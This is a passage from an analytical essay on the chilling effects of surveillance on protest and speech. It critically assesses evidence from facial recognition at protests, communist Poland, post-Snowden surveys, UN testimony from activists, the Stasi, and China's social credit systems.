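The clearest cases of preemption involve arrests. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests*, Moscow police reportedly use facial recognition to arrest people who may be on their way to a protest, while other protesters get a visit at home afterwards. The same cameras can therefore be used for both preemption and deterrence.

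### Backlash in communist Poland

Surveillance may also provoke protest. Hager and Krakowski (2024) weakened the best-known evidence for this when they corrected their own study of communist Poland in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* They had counted secret police officers in the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region, and compared the numbers with 276 strikes by the trade union Solidarność between 1980 and 1986. Each additional officer in a municipality was associated with 0.16 standard deviations more protests.

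The Polish secret police presumably also sent officers where they expected trouble, so Hager and Krakowski looked for variation in surveillance that the regime did not control. In the regime's early years, the secret police turned some Catholic priests into spies, who helped recruit other informers. The Church decided where priests served and could not know who would later prove corruptible. Municipalities that happened to have a corruptible priest therefore got more surveillance for reasons that had little to do with how rebellious they were.

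In the original version, this method estimated that each additional officer increased protests by 0.154 standard deviations. But the researchers had included the control variables in only one of the regression's two stages. With the controls in both, the estimate fell to 0.038, with a margin of error from about −0.06 to +0.14. Their other result, that surveillance reduced sabotage, became slightly stronger. They measured sabotage by how little people produced on Saturdays when the state expected them to work for free.

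The remaining evidence that surveillance caused the strikes is the correlation between them over time, which could also have arisen because officers were responding to unrest. The corrected estimate also gives no sign that surveillance prevented strikes, but about a quarter of the region's people belonged to Solidarność in 1981, and a movement that large protects its members much more than a small group can.

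Dissidents' testimonies suggest that surveillance could have encouraged protest in two ways: by making people angry and, because informers were everywhere, by making people want to prove they were not informers themselves. One man responded to such suspicions with a public hunger strike. Facial recognition may also cause anger, but it gives people no reason to suspect their friends, so they should feel less need to prove themselves under digital surveillance. This fits Xu's finding that informers damaged trust more than digital surveillance did.

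### Facial recognition at protests in democracies

Brookings' *How technology is altering citizen protests* (2025) describes how police in the United States track protesters with cameras, facial recognition, location data and data mining. In Britain, police first used live facial recognition at a protest on 16 May 2026, during an anti-immigration march in London, according to *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology.

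American immigration agents use Mobile Fortify, a smartphone app that scans a person's face and searches for it in several government databases. They used it in early 2026 during a large operation in Minnesota, where the city of Minneapolis estimates that agents made 4,000 arrests. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that some residents stayed home for weeks, but cites Human Rights Watch, which attributes this to agents' excessive and unpredictable use of force. Because agents scanned faces and used force in the same weeks, people's absence doesn't show which of the two they feared.

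A lawsuit from Maine is closer to a pure case of perceived monitoring. Two women who had observed immigration operations sued in February 2026, saying that agents had scanned their faces. According to Protect Democracy's *Hilton v Noem ECF 1 Complaint* (2026), an agent told one of them, Colleen Fagan, that "we have a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. In April, Protect Democracy's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) added the case of a woman who got a call warning that her spouse might end up on a watchlist for continuing to observe.

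The acting director of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) told Congress that no database tracks US citizens. The plaintiffs reply that if he is right, agents are lying about a database to intimidate people, according to OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026). Observers who believe the agents may hold back whether or not the database exists. But Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* (2026) reports that in March the judge refused an emergency order, partly because he had no evidence that the database existed.

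In July 2026, three other observers sued the Department of Homeland Security, saying that it had recorded them watching immigration agents and then revoked their trusted-traveller status, which speeds up airport and border checks. Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026) and Wilkins (2026), in *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers*, describe the suit. Losing that status is a small penalty, but other observers who hear about it may conclude that being identified can lead to punishment, which raises their expected cost of observing. News of one such case could therefore deter more people than the penalty itself.

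### Support for surveillance and turnout

Public opinion is easier to measure than turnout. In late 2022, as part of a five-country experiment, Karpa and Michael Rochlitz asked 1,000 Americans about an imaginary government platform that would combine facial recognition, video surveillance and government databases to prosecute people who violate law and order. When the description included the ability to identify people who had joined an unauthorised protest, about 41% of the Americans approved, the lowest share in any of the five countries, Karpa reports in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*.

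Approval was 33% among people under 30 and 51% among those over 60. Karpa suggests that young people are more likely to see themselves as targets. Approval differed little by political view, at 43% among liberals and 40% among conservatives, perhaps because each side was thinking of the other side's protests.

This doesn't show that young people protest less because of surveillance. In Stoycheff's Facebook experiment, people who firmly rejected surveillance were as willing to speak after a warning as without one. Disapproval can also turn into anger, one explanation for the Polish strikes. Even if the platform existed, a young person who disapproved of it might skip a protest, attend anyway, or attend because of the platform.

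No published study appears to measure a causal effect of surveillance on protest turnout in a democracy. Activists describe its effects in interviews, but interviews can't show how many people would otherwise have come. Turnout counts would also miss some reactions, since a protester who wears a mask because of surveillance counts the same as one without a mask. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (2026), from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, describes protesters who shield themselves from identification.

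The Chinese estimates are a poor guide to democracies, where police usually can't detain people on their way to a lawful march or send a grid worker to their door. If facial recognition in China works mainly by helping police stop protests before they happen, most of its effect shouldn't carry over to London or Minneapolis. Much of it could carry over if people stay home mainly because they fear being identified, though those who expect a fair trial have less to fear.

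## Who says they hold back, and what happens to their organisations?

Turnout counts can't show who stayed home or why, so researchers have also asked people directly whether they hold back. In surveys from the ten months after the Snowden leaks, the share who said they did ranged from one in six to three in five, mostly because researchers asked different groups different questions.

### Writers after the leaks

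PEN American Center, the US branch of an international writers' association, surveyed its members with help from a research firm. According to barnoldlaw (2014), in *Chills*, 528 of them responded online between 10 and 21 October 2013. PEN American Center's *NSA Surveillance Drives U.S. Writers to Self-Censor* (2013) reports that 28% of respondents had avoided or cut back on social media, and 24% had avoided certain topics on the phone or in emails. It also reports that 16% had avoided writing or speaking about a topic, 16% had refrained from searches or websites that might look suspicious, and 3% had turned down a meeting with someone the government might consider a threat.

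One writer gave up an idea for a book about Cold War civil defence after wondering how searches for "nuclear blast" and "bomb shelters" would look. Another avoided politics in a Skype call with a Palestinian writer because they feared a controversial remark might make it harder for that writer to travel. The expected-cost formula therefore has to include harm to other people.

Another 11% had seriously considered avoiding a topic but had not done so. PEN America's *Survey* adds them to the 16% who had avoided one and describes 27% of writers as having censored their ideas.

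Roughly one in seven of PEN's 3,800 or so members responded, and those who were angry about the NSA had more reason to do so. In the extreme case where no other member had cut back on social media, the share across the whole membership would be 4%, not 28%. Anger may also have influenced the answers, since reporting self-censorship is one way to object to surveillance. Two thirds of the respondents disapproved of the government's collection of phone and internet data, compared with 44% of the general public.

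A year later PEN surveyed 772 writers in 50 countries (PEN America, 2015). Writers in liberal democracies were nearly as worried about surveillance as those in countries with a long history of internal spying, though the respondents were self-selected (The Intercept, 2015). Self-selection probably made the two groups look more alike than they were, because worry makes writers in a democracy more likely to answer such a survey but may keep writers in a police state from answering.

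### Fear of disagreement

In August and September 2013, the Pew Research Center asked 1,801 American adults whether they would discuss the Snowden story. Hampton, Rainie and colleagues (2014), in *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'*, report that 86% were willing to discuss it in person, but among people who used Facebook or Twitter, only 42% would have posted about it there.

The 44-point gap is exaggerated because the 86% includes anyone willing to talk in at least one of four settings. 75% would talk about it at a family dinner, 71% at a restaurant with friends, 68% at a community meeting and 66% at work. Among Facebook users, 43% would join a discussion on Facebook, so the gap between work and Facebook is 23 points.

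People were also more willing to talk if they thought their listeners agreed with them. Hampton and colleagues describe them as about three times more likely to join the conversation at work, but their figure of 2.92 is an odds ratio. If 60% of those who expected disagreement were willing to talk, an odds ratio of 2.92 would mean that 81% of those who expected agreement were, only about a third more.

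A difference of 21 points would still be several times larger than the effects of surveillance reminders in Kazakhstan and Switzerland. Some of the difference may have another cause, since people who often talk politics at work get to know which colleagues agree with them. But it suggests that in everyday conversation people worry more about colleagues than about the NSA.

The survey can't show whether surveillance silenced anyone, because Hampton and colleagues did not ask people why they stayed quiet. They doubted that the average American had changed their behaviour much by then, since the leaks about Americans had so far mostly concerned records of who contacted whom, rather than what they said. They do suggest that people may stay quiet on social media partly because posts last and a future employer may find them, which is a form of perceived monitoring.

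### Monitoring compared with a personal threat

Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, separated the fear of being watched from the fear of being punished. In March 2014 he asked 1,212 American internet users, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, how they would respond to imagined situations. If they knew the government was monitoring online activity, 62% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics, including 22% who said "much less likely". If they had personally received a legal threat over something they had posted, those figures were 75% and 40%. A vague law against cyberbullying would deter 39%.

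| Imagined situation | More careful about what they say online | More careful about what they search for |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent receives a legal threat | 81% | 59% |
| Government monitors online activity | 78% | 78% |
| Friend receives a legal threat | 76% | 77% |
| Internet company monitors online activity | 61% | 65% |

A threat to the respondent had the largest effect on speech but the smallest on searching. That threat concerned something the respondent had posted, which gave them little reason to worry about their searches. The threat to a friend concerned illegal downloading, which often starts with a search. Respondents seem to have worked out which activities each threat covered, and this fits the punishment account better than a general tendency to conform. Some of their caution may have been about unlawful downloads, and that part would not be a chilling effect.

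Penney also found that younger people and women were more likely to hold back, but these differences are small. He measured them with a statistic called gamma, which compares pairs of respondents who differ on both variables, such as age and caution:

**γ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)**

Gamma is calculated from pairs of people who differ on both variables. It is the share of pairs in which the person who ranks higher on one variable also ranks higher on the other, minus the share in which that person ranks lower. For age and caution about speaking under government monitoring, gamma was −0.07, so the younger person was more cautious in 53.5% of these pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. For age and caution about searching, gamma was −0.17 and the share was 58.5%.

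Government monitoring affected women and men equally. After a personal legal threat, the woman was more cautious about speaking in about 60% of the woman–man pairs whose answers differed (γ = 0.19). With the cyberbullying law, men were more likely than women to say they would share less of what they had created (γ = −0.14). Penney suggests that the law might encourage women to share more because it protects them from harassment.

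Predictions like these are a poor measure of the size of a chilling effect, because "somewhat less likely" doesn't specify how much less. If all of the 62% wrote a tenth less about sensitive topics and everyone else wrote as much as before, the total would fall by about 6%. When Karpa warned people in Kazakhstan that their government might be watching, refusals to answer rose by only 3.3 percentage points. Penney's respondents had also had nine months to adjust to the Snowden leaks, so those who had already adjusted could truthfully answer that government monitoring would have no further effect.

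### Feeling watched and changing nothing

Muslim Americans had more reason than most to expect surveillance after September 11, 2001. In a 2007 survey by the legal scholar Dawinder Sidhu, 70.7% of Muslim American respondents believed the government was monitoring them, but 89.1% reported no change in what they did online. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least about 85% of those who believed they were being monitored reported no change.

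This suggests that perceived monitoring does not automatically lead to silence. Someone who thinks the government reads her email may also think nothing in it could hurt her, or may refuse on principle to be intimidated. But the survey may have missed some people who did change their behaviour, since frightened respondents may hide it from a stranger. Others may have become careful on the phone or at the mosque instead of online, or may have been careful for so long that they no longer think of it as a change.

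The wording probably explains much of the difference between this survey and those that found more self-censorship. In the Swiss survey by Büchi and colleagues, withholding one comment in ten years was enough to count someone among the 45% who do not always share their opinion online. To report a change, however, people have to remember how they used to behave and notice a difference.

The surveys covered Swiss users' opinions, American writers' topics and Muslim Americans' habits, so averaging their results would mean little. Comparisons within one survey are safer. Among the Swiss users, 45% reported holding back opinions and 20% reported avoiding information. Among the PEN writers, 28% reported cutting back on social media and 16% reported avoiding information. These gaps may exist because looking something up is less visible to others than posting.

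### Students and visa holders

Fear of monitoring is harder to separate from fear of punishment when a government gives people reason for both at once. In March 2025, US immigration agents detained Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, after the State Department revoked her visa. She had co-written a student newspaper article criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. In June 2025, the State Department told student visa applicants to make their social media profiles public so that officials could screen them.

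Öztürk signed her article, so officials could identify her without surveillance. In the expected-cost formula, her case raised other foreign students' estimates of how likely and how severe punishment would be, while the screening rule raised their estimate of the chance that someone would notice their posts. A student who fears only punishment might stop signing articles but still like posts or argue in group chats. One who fears screening might delete old posts, even on topics that have not yet led to anyone losing a visa. A survey that asks only whether students post less would count both students without distinguishing them.

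According to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects of Trump’s War on Free Speech* (2026), Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that fear keeps many young Americans who dislike Donald Trump's second presidency from protesting. They blame surveillance together with personal threats, uncertainty and abuse of power. The explanation is plausible, but most people who dislike a government never march against it, even where they have nothing to fear. To show that fear is responsible, researchers would need to find that, among young people equally unhappy with the president, those who are more afraid protest less.

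Gina Romero, the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, writes in *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (2026) that universities rapidly installed advanced surveillance networks to curtail student organizing as the pro-Palestinian movement grew. Universities can also suspend the students they watch, so a student who stays away from a campus protest may not know whether surveillance or the risk of suspension deterred her.

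### How surveillance reaches an organisation

The public loses what people would have said when they stop posting, and if an organisation's members stop trusting each other, even those who are not afraid lose a way to act together.

The main evidence comes from two sets of testimony. In *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) draw on 44 interviews, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, with opposition members, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists. They chose people who had experienced direct government surveillance or strongly suspected it.

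Romero, Fussey and Murray then produced a much wider study for the UN, *Pushed into the Shadows*, in April 2026. They gathered testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states, all targets of digital surveillance, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. Romero presented the report to the UN Human Rights Council on 23 June 2026 (Ghosh 2026, *On the State's Radar*).

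The researchers sought out people who had been watched, so the testimony can show how surveillance harms an organisation but not how often it does. The UN study averaged fewer than two participants per state, too few to compare countries. Fussey and Murray worked on both studies, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if separate teams had done them.

An activist in Zimbabwe said that intelligence agents used to enrol at the university and join student groups, and that the groups' plans then leaked. Because members can rarely prove who is an informer, they come to suspect everyone. Another Zimbabwean activist began leaving evenings out with friends without saying goodbye after hearing that fellow activists were under surveillance.

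Informers may matter more than the technology. In Xu's experiment in China, informers lowered students' trust in each other more than twice as much as digital monitoring did. The people interviewed in Uganda and Zimbabwe faced both, and Murray and colleagues argue that the effects of a single technique can't be separated from the rest, so the interviews are better evidence about surveillance as a whole than about dataveillance.

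**Recruitment.** One Zimbabwean activist's group replaced large demonstrations with small ones among trusted friends, because a stranger might expose the organizers. Suppose an open invitation reaches 5,000 people and 2% of them come, which makes a march of 100. If the organizers instead invite only 20 friends and half of them come, the march has ten people. The other 90 weren't frightened away; they never heard about the march. A survey of the public would find no chilling effect, and arrest records would show no preemption. The chilling effect is on the organizers, and it shrinks the march more than a tenfold increase in public fear might.

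Romero (2026), in *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide*, describes the same problem in movements elsewhere, which can't expand beyond people who already trust each other and split up their projects so that trouble with one does not spread to the others.

People outside the group also keep their distance. One Ugandan said embassies interact with the interviewee's circle as little as possible because they think it is under surveillance. People also fear guilt by association in countries with milder governments. Murray and colleagues cite research on British protests against fracking, a method of extracting gas, where landowners let protesters camp on their land but withdrew permission after police contacted them.

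Spyware can have the same effect on a single person. When the spyware Pegasus takes over an activist's phone, colleagues stop texting the activist for fear that the watchers will see their messages too, according to *Digital surveillance is breaking activist mental health* (Romero, 2026). That fear is reasonable, and so one infected phone can cut off contact with people whom nobody has targeted.

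Groups that distrust their phones travel to hold sensitive meetings in person, and some pay salaries in cryptocurrency. Both take time and money that would otherwise go to the group's work, and Romero writes that smaller and rural associations suffer most. Groups that post less to avoid prosecution become less visible to donors, so they may lose income while their costs rise. Some have deleted their websites and archives to protect staff, and later have to rebuild the lost knowledge.

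The testimony doesn't show how much money organisations lost by going quiet. Romero notes that the sector is already in a funding crisis, so a group whose donations fall after it goes quiet might have lost them anyway. Comparing the financial accounts of groups that went quiet with those of similar groups that did not would help separate the effect of going quiet from that of the crisis.

Organisations also remove critical vocabulary from campaign materials and donor reports, and some relabel human rights work as neutral aid, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report*. This looks like the conformity that Penney describes, except that the groups do it deliberately. A Ugandan activist who used to speak plainly on television now talks "in parables" because media house owners, fearing for themselves, asked for a softer tone.

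Some of what people withhold still reaches the public through others. A well-known Zimbabwean said that about a third of their tweets contain information from people in civil society, government and business who are afraid to post it themselves. Counting only the people who have stopped posting would therefore overestimate how much information the public has lost. But the information in those tweets now depends on one person, whom the government could arrest.

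The UN study also describes depression, burnout and post-traumatic stress, which drive some activists out of human rights work. In Chile and Brazil, people in communities that the authorities watched with drones went indoors when they heard one. Some activists cut ties with elderly parents or young children to protect them from retaliation. Romero attributes the trauma directly to digital surveillance and calls it the product of a carefully designed mechanism. Testimony alone can't establish either claim, because some of the same activists also suffered break-ins and anonymous calls from people who knew their whereabouts, and because the targets' accounts can't show what a government intended.

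In Zimbabwe, the effects of surveillance and violence are even harder to separate. Interviewees said that forced disappearances happen, and one said that people who probe or speak out fear they will disappear. The authorities may use cameras or phone taps to decide whom to take, but people mostly fear the disappearance itself. The same equipment would probably do less damage in a country without disappearances, but the interviews can't show how much less.

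### East Germany after the Stasi

Damage to trust can outlast the government that caused it. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared East German counties with different numbers of Stasi informers per inhabitant. Like the Polish secret police, the Stasi may have sent more informers to places where it expected trouble.

The researchers therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. Each district had its own Stasi administration, and some administrations recruited more informers than others. Two such counties should be alike in most respects, but one may have had more informers because of a decision made outside the county. Any later difference between them is then more likely to come from the informers than from differences between their residents.

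More than a decade after reunification, people in counties that had had more informers trusted each other and their institutions less and took less part in politics. These counties also had lower incomes and more unemployment. Because people without work also tend to trust less and vote less, some of the lost participation may come from poverty that surveillance helped to cause rather than from any remaining fear.

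The border comparison also depends on the districts not differing in other ways that still matter. If a district administration that recruited many informers also ran its schools or factories differently, the comparison would include those effects. Migration after 1989 could also bias the comparison, because those who left may have been more trusting or more ambitious than those who stayed.

After 1989, the Stasi's victims could read their files and learn which friends and colleagues had informed on them. Dataveillance has no such informants to discover, so it may do less lasting damage to trust between neighbours. It could still damage trust in institutions for just as long, since people who learn that the state recorded their messages have the same reason to resent it as people who learn that it paid their neighbours to inform on them.

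## What did China's social credit systems do to behaviour?

A social credit system attaches rewards and penalties to a person's record, so it works more openly than the Stasi, whose secret files left people guessing what it held against them. In 2014 China's State Council, the national cabinet, published a plan to build one by 2020. According to Good Authority's *What do people in China think about ‘social credit’ monitoring?* (2019), the plan called for assessing citizens, businesses and other organisations on creditworthiness, respect for the law and compliance with the government's ideology.

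China has no national system that gives every citizen a single score, though many people outside the country believe it does. Creemers (2018), in *China's Social Credit System*, described a relatively crude "ecosystem of initiatives" rather than one integrated system. *Multiple Social Credit Systems in China* (2019) identifies four main types of system, which rest on different assumptions and work in different ways.

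### Blacklists, city pilots and commercial scores

The blacklists have the widest reach. Courts list people who fail to carry out a judgment, usually by not paying a debt, and bar them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. Regulators keep lists for their own fields, such as tax.

By 2018, 43 city governments also ran their own pilots, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research summary from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. Fu and Hou count at least 62. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, has scored each resident since 2014, while other cities only keep lists. People on a "redlist" of trustworthy people might pay less tax, while those on a blacklist might lose access to trains, hotels, good schools, government jobs or loans, or see their names on a billboard. Most pilots were databases that government offices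 shared, with little real-time surveillance and few advanced algorithms.

Commercial scores reached far more people. The best known is Sesame Credit, run by Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. It works much like a loyalty scheme. Users join voluntarily, and a high score gets them cheaper loans or a rental bicycle without a deposit.

The central government has since limited what cities can do. In December 2020 the State Council's General Office ordered officials to blacklist and penalise people only where they have a legal basis, and national catalogues now list the records and penalties the law allows. In March 2025 the Communist Party leadership and the State Council issued 23 further measures on sharing records, managing lists and letting people repair a bad record, none of which introduces a score for every citizen. An article from the Rotterdam School of Management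 in January 2026 still referred to China's "nationwide system", a description that is accurate for the court blacklists but not for the scores.

At least 10 local governments wrote penalties for protesters and petitioners (people who take complaints to higher officials) into their social credit schemes. *Digital Dystopia*, by the economist Jean Tirole, quotes the scholar Xin Dai's warning that officials could use the schemes in Suining and Qingzhen to keep residents from complaining online, petitioning or protesting. SCCEI concludes from the ten cases that repression through local schemes is common. But even if all ten were pilots, they would make up less than a quarter of the 43 pilots, and a written rule doesn't show how often officials applied it.

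### Who knew about the scoring?

*China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users between February and April 2018. More than 80% used a commercial social credit score, but only 7% said they were part of a government pilot. According to *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, published by the Berlin research institute MERICS, 43% actually lived in a place with a pilot, and only 11% of those residents knew they were in it.

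Some of the 7% who said they were in a government pilot were probably mistaken. Eleven per cent of the 43% living in pilot areas is 4.7% of the sample, so about a third of those who said they were in a pilot lived somewhere without one. They may have confused a commercial app with a government scheme. A mistaken belief can still make someone cautious, but nearly nine in ten residents of pilot areas did not know that the city was assessing them, so the pilots could not have frightened them into silence.

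### What people said they changed

Kostka and Lukas Antoine found in *Fostering Model Citizenship* (2020) that survey respondents reported changing their behaviour in only a few areas, mainly mobile payments, online shopping and obeying traffic rules. Kostka writes in Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?* (2020) that nearly everyone who knew they were in a government pilot had changed something, often by volunteering or donating more. This group was only 7% of the sample, or about 155 people. A majority of those who used commercial scores had also changed at least one habit.

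Freie Universität Berlin's *Study* (2018) reports that 72% of respondents had let a company's social credit rating influence what they bought. This figure has little to do with being scored, since a diner who avoids a badly rated restaurant is responding to the restaurant's score rather than her own.

Two other figures are closer to measures of a chilling effect. About 18% had changed what they posted online to protect their own score, and 17% had removed contacts from their social networks. Only 7% thought they were in a government pilot, so if the 18% refers to the whole sample, at least 11 of those points come from people who did not. Most of the reported caution was therefore probably about commercial scores. The companies didn't publish their formulas, so users could not be sure whether a post affected their score.

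The question about posts covers political opinions, insults, rumours and party photographs, so the 18% would include both a user who deleted a joke about an official and one who stopped swearing. The question in Büchi and colleagues' Swiss survey covered harm from any data trace, while the Chinese one covered only harm to a score, so the Swiss figure of 45% doesn't mean that the Swiss are more afraid.

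More people had changed their behaviour to improve their rating than to avoid punishment. A chilling effect requires fear, so volunteering at a care home for points is not an example of one. But once people rely on a reward, losing it can resemble a penalty. About 40% of the city dwellers in the survey had scores that exempted them from deposits for services such as shared bicycles and cars, and they would notice if they lost that benefit. Kostka's questions about posts and contacts were specifically about avoiding a lower score, so the answers measure caution even though rewards mattered more overall.

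### Why approval says little about free speech

In the same survey, 80% of respondents approved of social credit systems, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Approval was 82% in cities and 68% in rural areas, and it was highest among older, richer and better-educated people. Kostka attributes these results to city residents getting more of the benefits, and to many people seeing the systems as a remedy for food scandals, fraud and weak law enforcement. Her interviewees worried little about surveillance because many assumed that the security services could already see their data, so a score would hardly make them feel more watched.

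The survey software offered the questionnaire to more than 350,000 people, and about 0.6% took part. The sample matches China's internet users on age, gender and region, but it may leave out people who distrust online surveys. Kostka acknowledges that respondents may have been careful, but thinks their approval is mostly genuine because half of them approved strongly and interviews confirmed it. Neither reason is strong, since a nervous person can tick "strongly approve" as easily as "somewhat approve" and may be even more guarded with an interviewer. Kostka also suggests that some of the 19% who were neutral may have been hiding doubts. A list experiment, which lets people reveal a view without stating it, would be a better test.

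In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) tested whether people approve of social credit systems because they don't know about the systems' political uses. In 2019 they randomly assigned 750 students at three Chinese universities to four groups. One group read about the system punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident, one read about it punishing a citizen who had criticised the government, one read about both, and one read about neither.

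Average support for social credit was 7.5 out of 10. Learning that the system can punish critics lowered support by 12%, or about 0.9 points, while the drunk-driver story did not raise it. The fall was larger among students who got their information only from state media, which had told them little about repression. Of 646 state media reports on social credit, 2.8% were at all negative, and only one mentioned possible political repression, in a single sentence.

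Karpa found the opposite pattern in Kazakhstan, where his warning had the most effect on people who followed foreign news. The two results are compatible because he measured whether people would answer political questions, while Xu and colleagues measured what people thought of a policy. News of repression should change opinions most among people who hadn't already heard it, but people may need to know which topics are dangerous before a warning makes them avoid those topics.

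The 12% fall in support is not a chilling effect, because students had to criticise a government policy to register their disapproval. They did so just after reading that the system punishes people who criticise the government. Any students who were too frightened to do this would have kept their stated support high, so the real loss of support may have been larger. Support can also stay high while people censor themselves, because those who never criticise the government lose nothing when it punishes critics. Their approval doesn't show whether others have stopped posting.

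Support also depends on what officials monitor. *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system* (Xu, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,600 people in China that compared monitoring of financial and social behaviour, and Western and Chinese descriptions of the system. Both the type of behaviour and the description affected people's views, according to the University of Rhode Island's *PSC Professors examine public support for China's social credit system* (2026).

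### How people treat low scorers

Scores can also influence behaviour because other people may avoid someone with a low score. Xu and colleagues also analysed an online survey of 2,028 Chinese internet users, in which 62% said they would look at a low-scoring friend differently or hesitate to think well of them.

Genevsky (2025), in *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, ran three experiments with more than 2,400 people, none of them in China. He told participants that their score of A, B or C was based on their answers about their finances, morals and social status, but he assigned the scores at random, so the A group was no more trustworthy than the C group.

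In the first experiment, 1,116 online participants played in groups of four. Each decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to put into a shared pot, which Genevsky tripled and divided equally. When players could see scores, they contributed 1.83 less on average (presumably cents, so under 4% of the bonus). They contributed 2.92 more for each step that a partner's score rose, from C to B or from B to A. Players with three A partners would therefore contribute about 17.5 more than players with three C partners, nearly ten times the average fall from showing scores. Participants who received an unearned A were also less generous than people without scores.

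In the second experiment, 773 students could send some of their ten credits to a partner, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. Students sent 0.17 credits less when they could see scores, but this is weak evidence because everyone played the round without scores first, and people may become less generous as a game goes on. The receivers' behaviour is stronger evidence. For the same amount sent, they returned 0.38 credits more for each step up in the sender's score.

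In the third experiment, 557 students saw evidence that contradicted the scores. They were shown each player's score and how much the player had given in an earlier game, from $0 to $10, and rated how much they would like that player as a partner. The regression coefficients imply that a C player who had given $10 was about as desirable as an A player who had given $6.50.

According to the Rotterdam School of Management's article, people with low scores often come from disadvantaged backgrounds. That may be true of real schemes, but the experiments can't show it because they assigned scores at random. The scores also never changed, so the experiments can't show whether people behave better, or more cautiously, to keep a good score.

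In *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags did base scores on conduct. In Munich in 2022, 148 participants, mostly students, repeatedly played a similar game in groups of four. One player could send up to 10 units, the researchers doubled them, and the receiver decided how much to return. In two versions, a system graded receivers from A to E on how fairly they had returned money, and senders could look up the grade before sending. Some players saw only the grades, while others also saw their own points and the range for each grade. In a third version, the system only reminded people to be fair.

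| | Reminders only | Grades | Grades and points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent, out of 10 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 7.92 |
| Share returned | 52% | 59% | 67% |
| Sent to a C partner, compared with an A partner | no grades | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| Gap in earnings within a group | 3.97 | 1.84 | 1.26 |

Seeing the points made people behave better and trust each other more, but it also made them punish a C partner almost twice as harshly. Loefflad and colleagues also report average earnings of 14.95 units per round in this version, compared with 13.14 with reminders only. The 14.95 is probably a misprint. Each unit sent creates one extra unit for a pair of players, so average earnings should be 10 plus half the amount sent, or 13.96. The same calculation gives results within 0.3 units of the reported earnings in the other two versions.

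The members of a group influence each other, so the experiment is closer to comparing 13 groups per version than 50 independent people. It also didn't test vague rules, because everyone knew that the system graded fairness. It still suggests that a city that openly deducted points for petitioning would deter more petitions than one that kept its formula secret. A secret formula might instead make people cautious about many more things, as Penney's conformity theory predicts.

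### How a score could suppress dissent without police

Tirole's model shows how a state could use these social reactions against its critics. Each person in the model makes two choices. The first is whether to treat others decently (*a* = 1) or not (*a* = 0), and the second is whether to comply politically (*b* = 1) or dissent (*b* = 0). Her payoff is

**(v × e − c) × a + μ × R(acquaintances) + ν × R(strangers) − θ × b**

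*c* is what a person gives up by behaving decently, *e* is how much others benefit, and *v* is how much she cares about that benefit. *R* is how decent others think she is, given what they can see. *μ* is how much she values her reputation among people who know her, and *ν* is how much she values it among strangers, such as a new landlord or a customer. *θ* is how much she dislikes complying.

If the government publishes the two choices separately, strangers ignore her politics and judge her only on her decency. Complying then gains her nothing, so she does it only if she doesn't mind (θ ≤ 0). Now suppose the government publishes a single rating, which is good only if she is both decent and compliant. Strangers can't tell whether a bad rating means that she cheats people or that she signed a petition. Someone who would behave decently anyway now complies if

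**θ < ν × [R(good rating) − R(bad rating)]**

Suppose a woman would lose her good rating if she kept petitioning. The rating is worth 30 dollars to her in her dealings with strangers, and she would give up only 20 dollars to keep petitioning, so she stops. A neighbour in the same position who would give up 50 dollars carries on. The police don't have to do anything, because landlords and customers impose the penalty without meaning to punish dissent.

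Tirole's model depends on the assumption that people care about each other's decency but not each other's politics, and have to rely on the state's rating to judge decency. The rating has no power where everyone knows everyone, because friends have already seen how a person behaves and learn from a bad rating only that the person dissents. Competing private ratings would weaken it too, because customers want to know who cheats, and a company would leave the politics out. Tirole concludes that the government would have to eliminate independent ratings.

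The threat also weakens as dissent spreads. If a blacklist holds 90 cheats and 10 petitioners, strangers have good reason to be wary of anyone on it. If another 90 petitioners join the list, fewer than half of the people on it are cheats, and a bad rating becomes easier to excuse. Society could therefore settle into either widespread compliance or widespread dissent, depending on what people expect others to do.

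In a harsher version of the model, associating with a dissenter also lowers a person's own rating. People with good ratings then drop dissenters, and others comply for fear of losing their friends. Similarly, 17% of respondents in Kostka's survey had removed contacts, although they may have been worried about friends with unpaid debts rather than dissidents. A political group that recruits through trusted friends may be harmed more by losing contacts than by losing posts.

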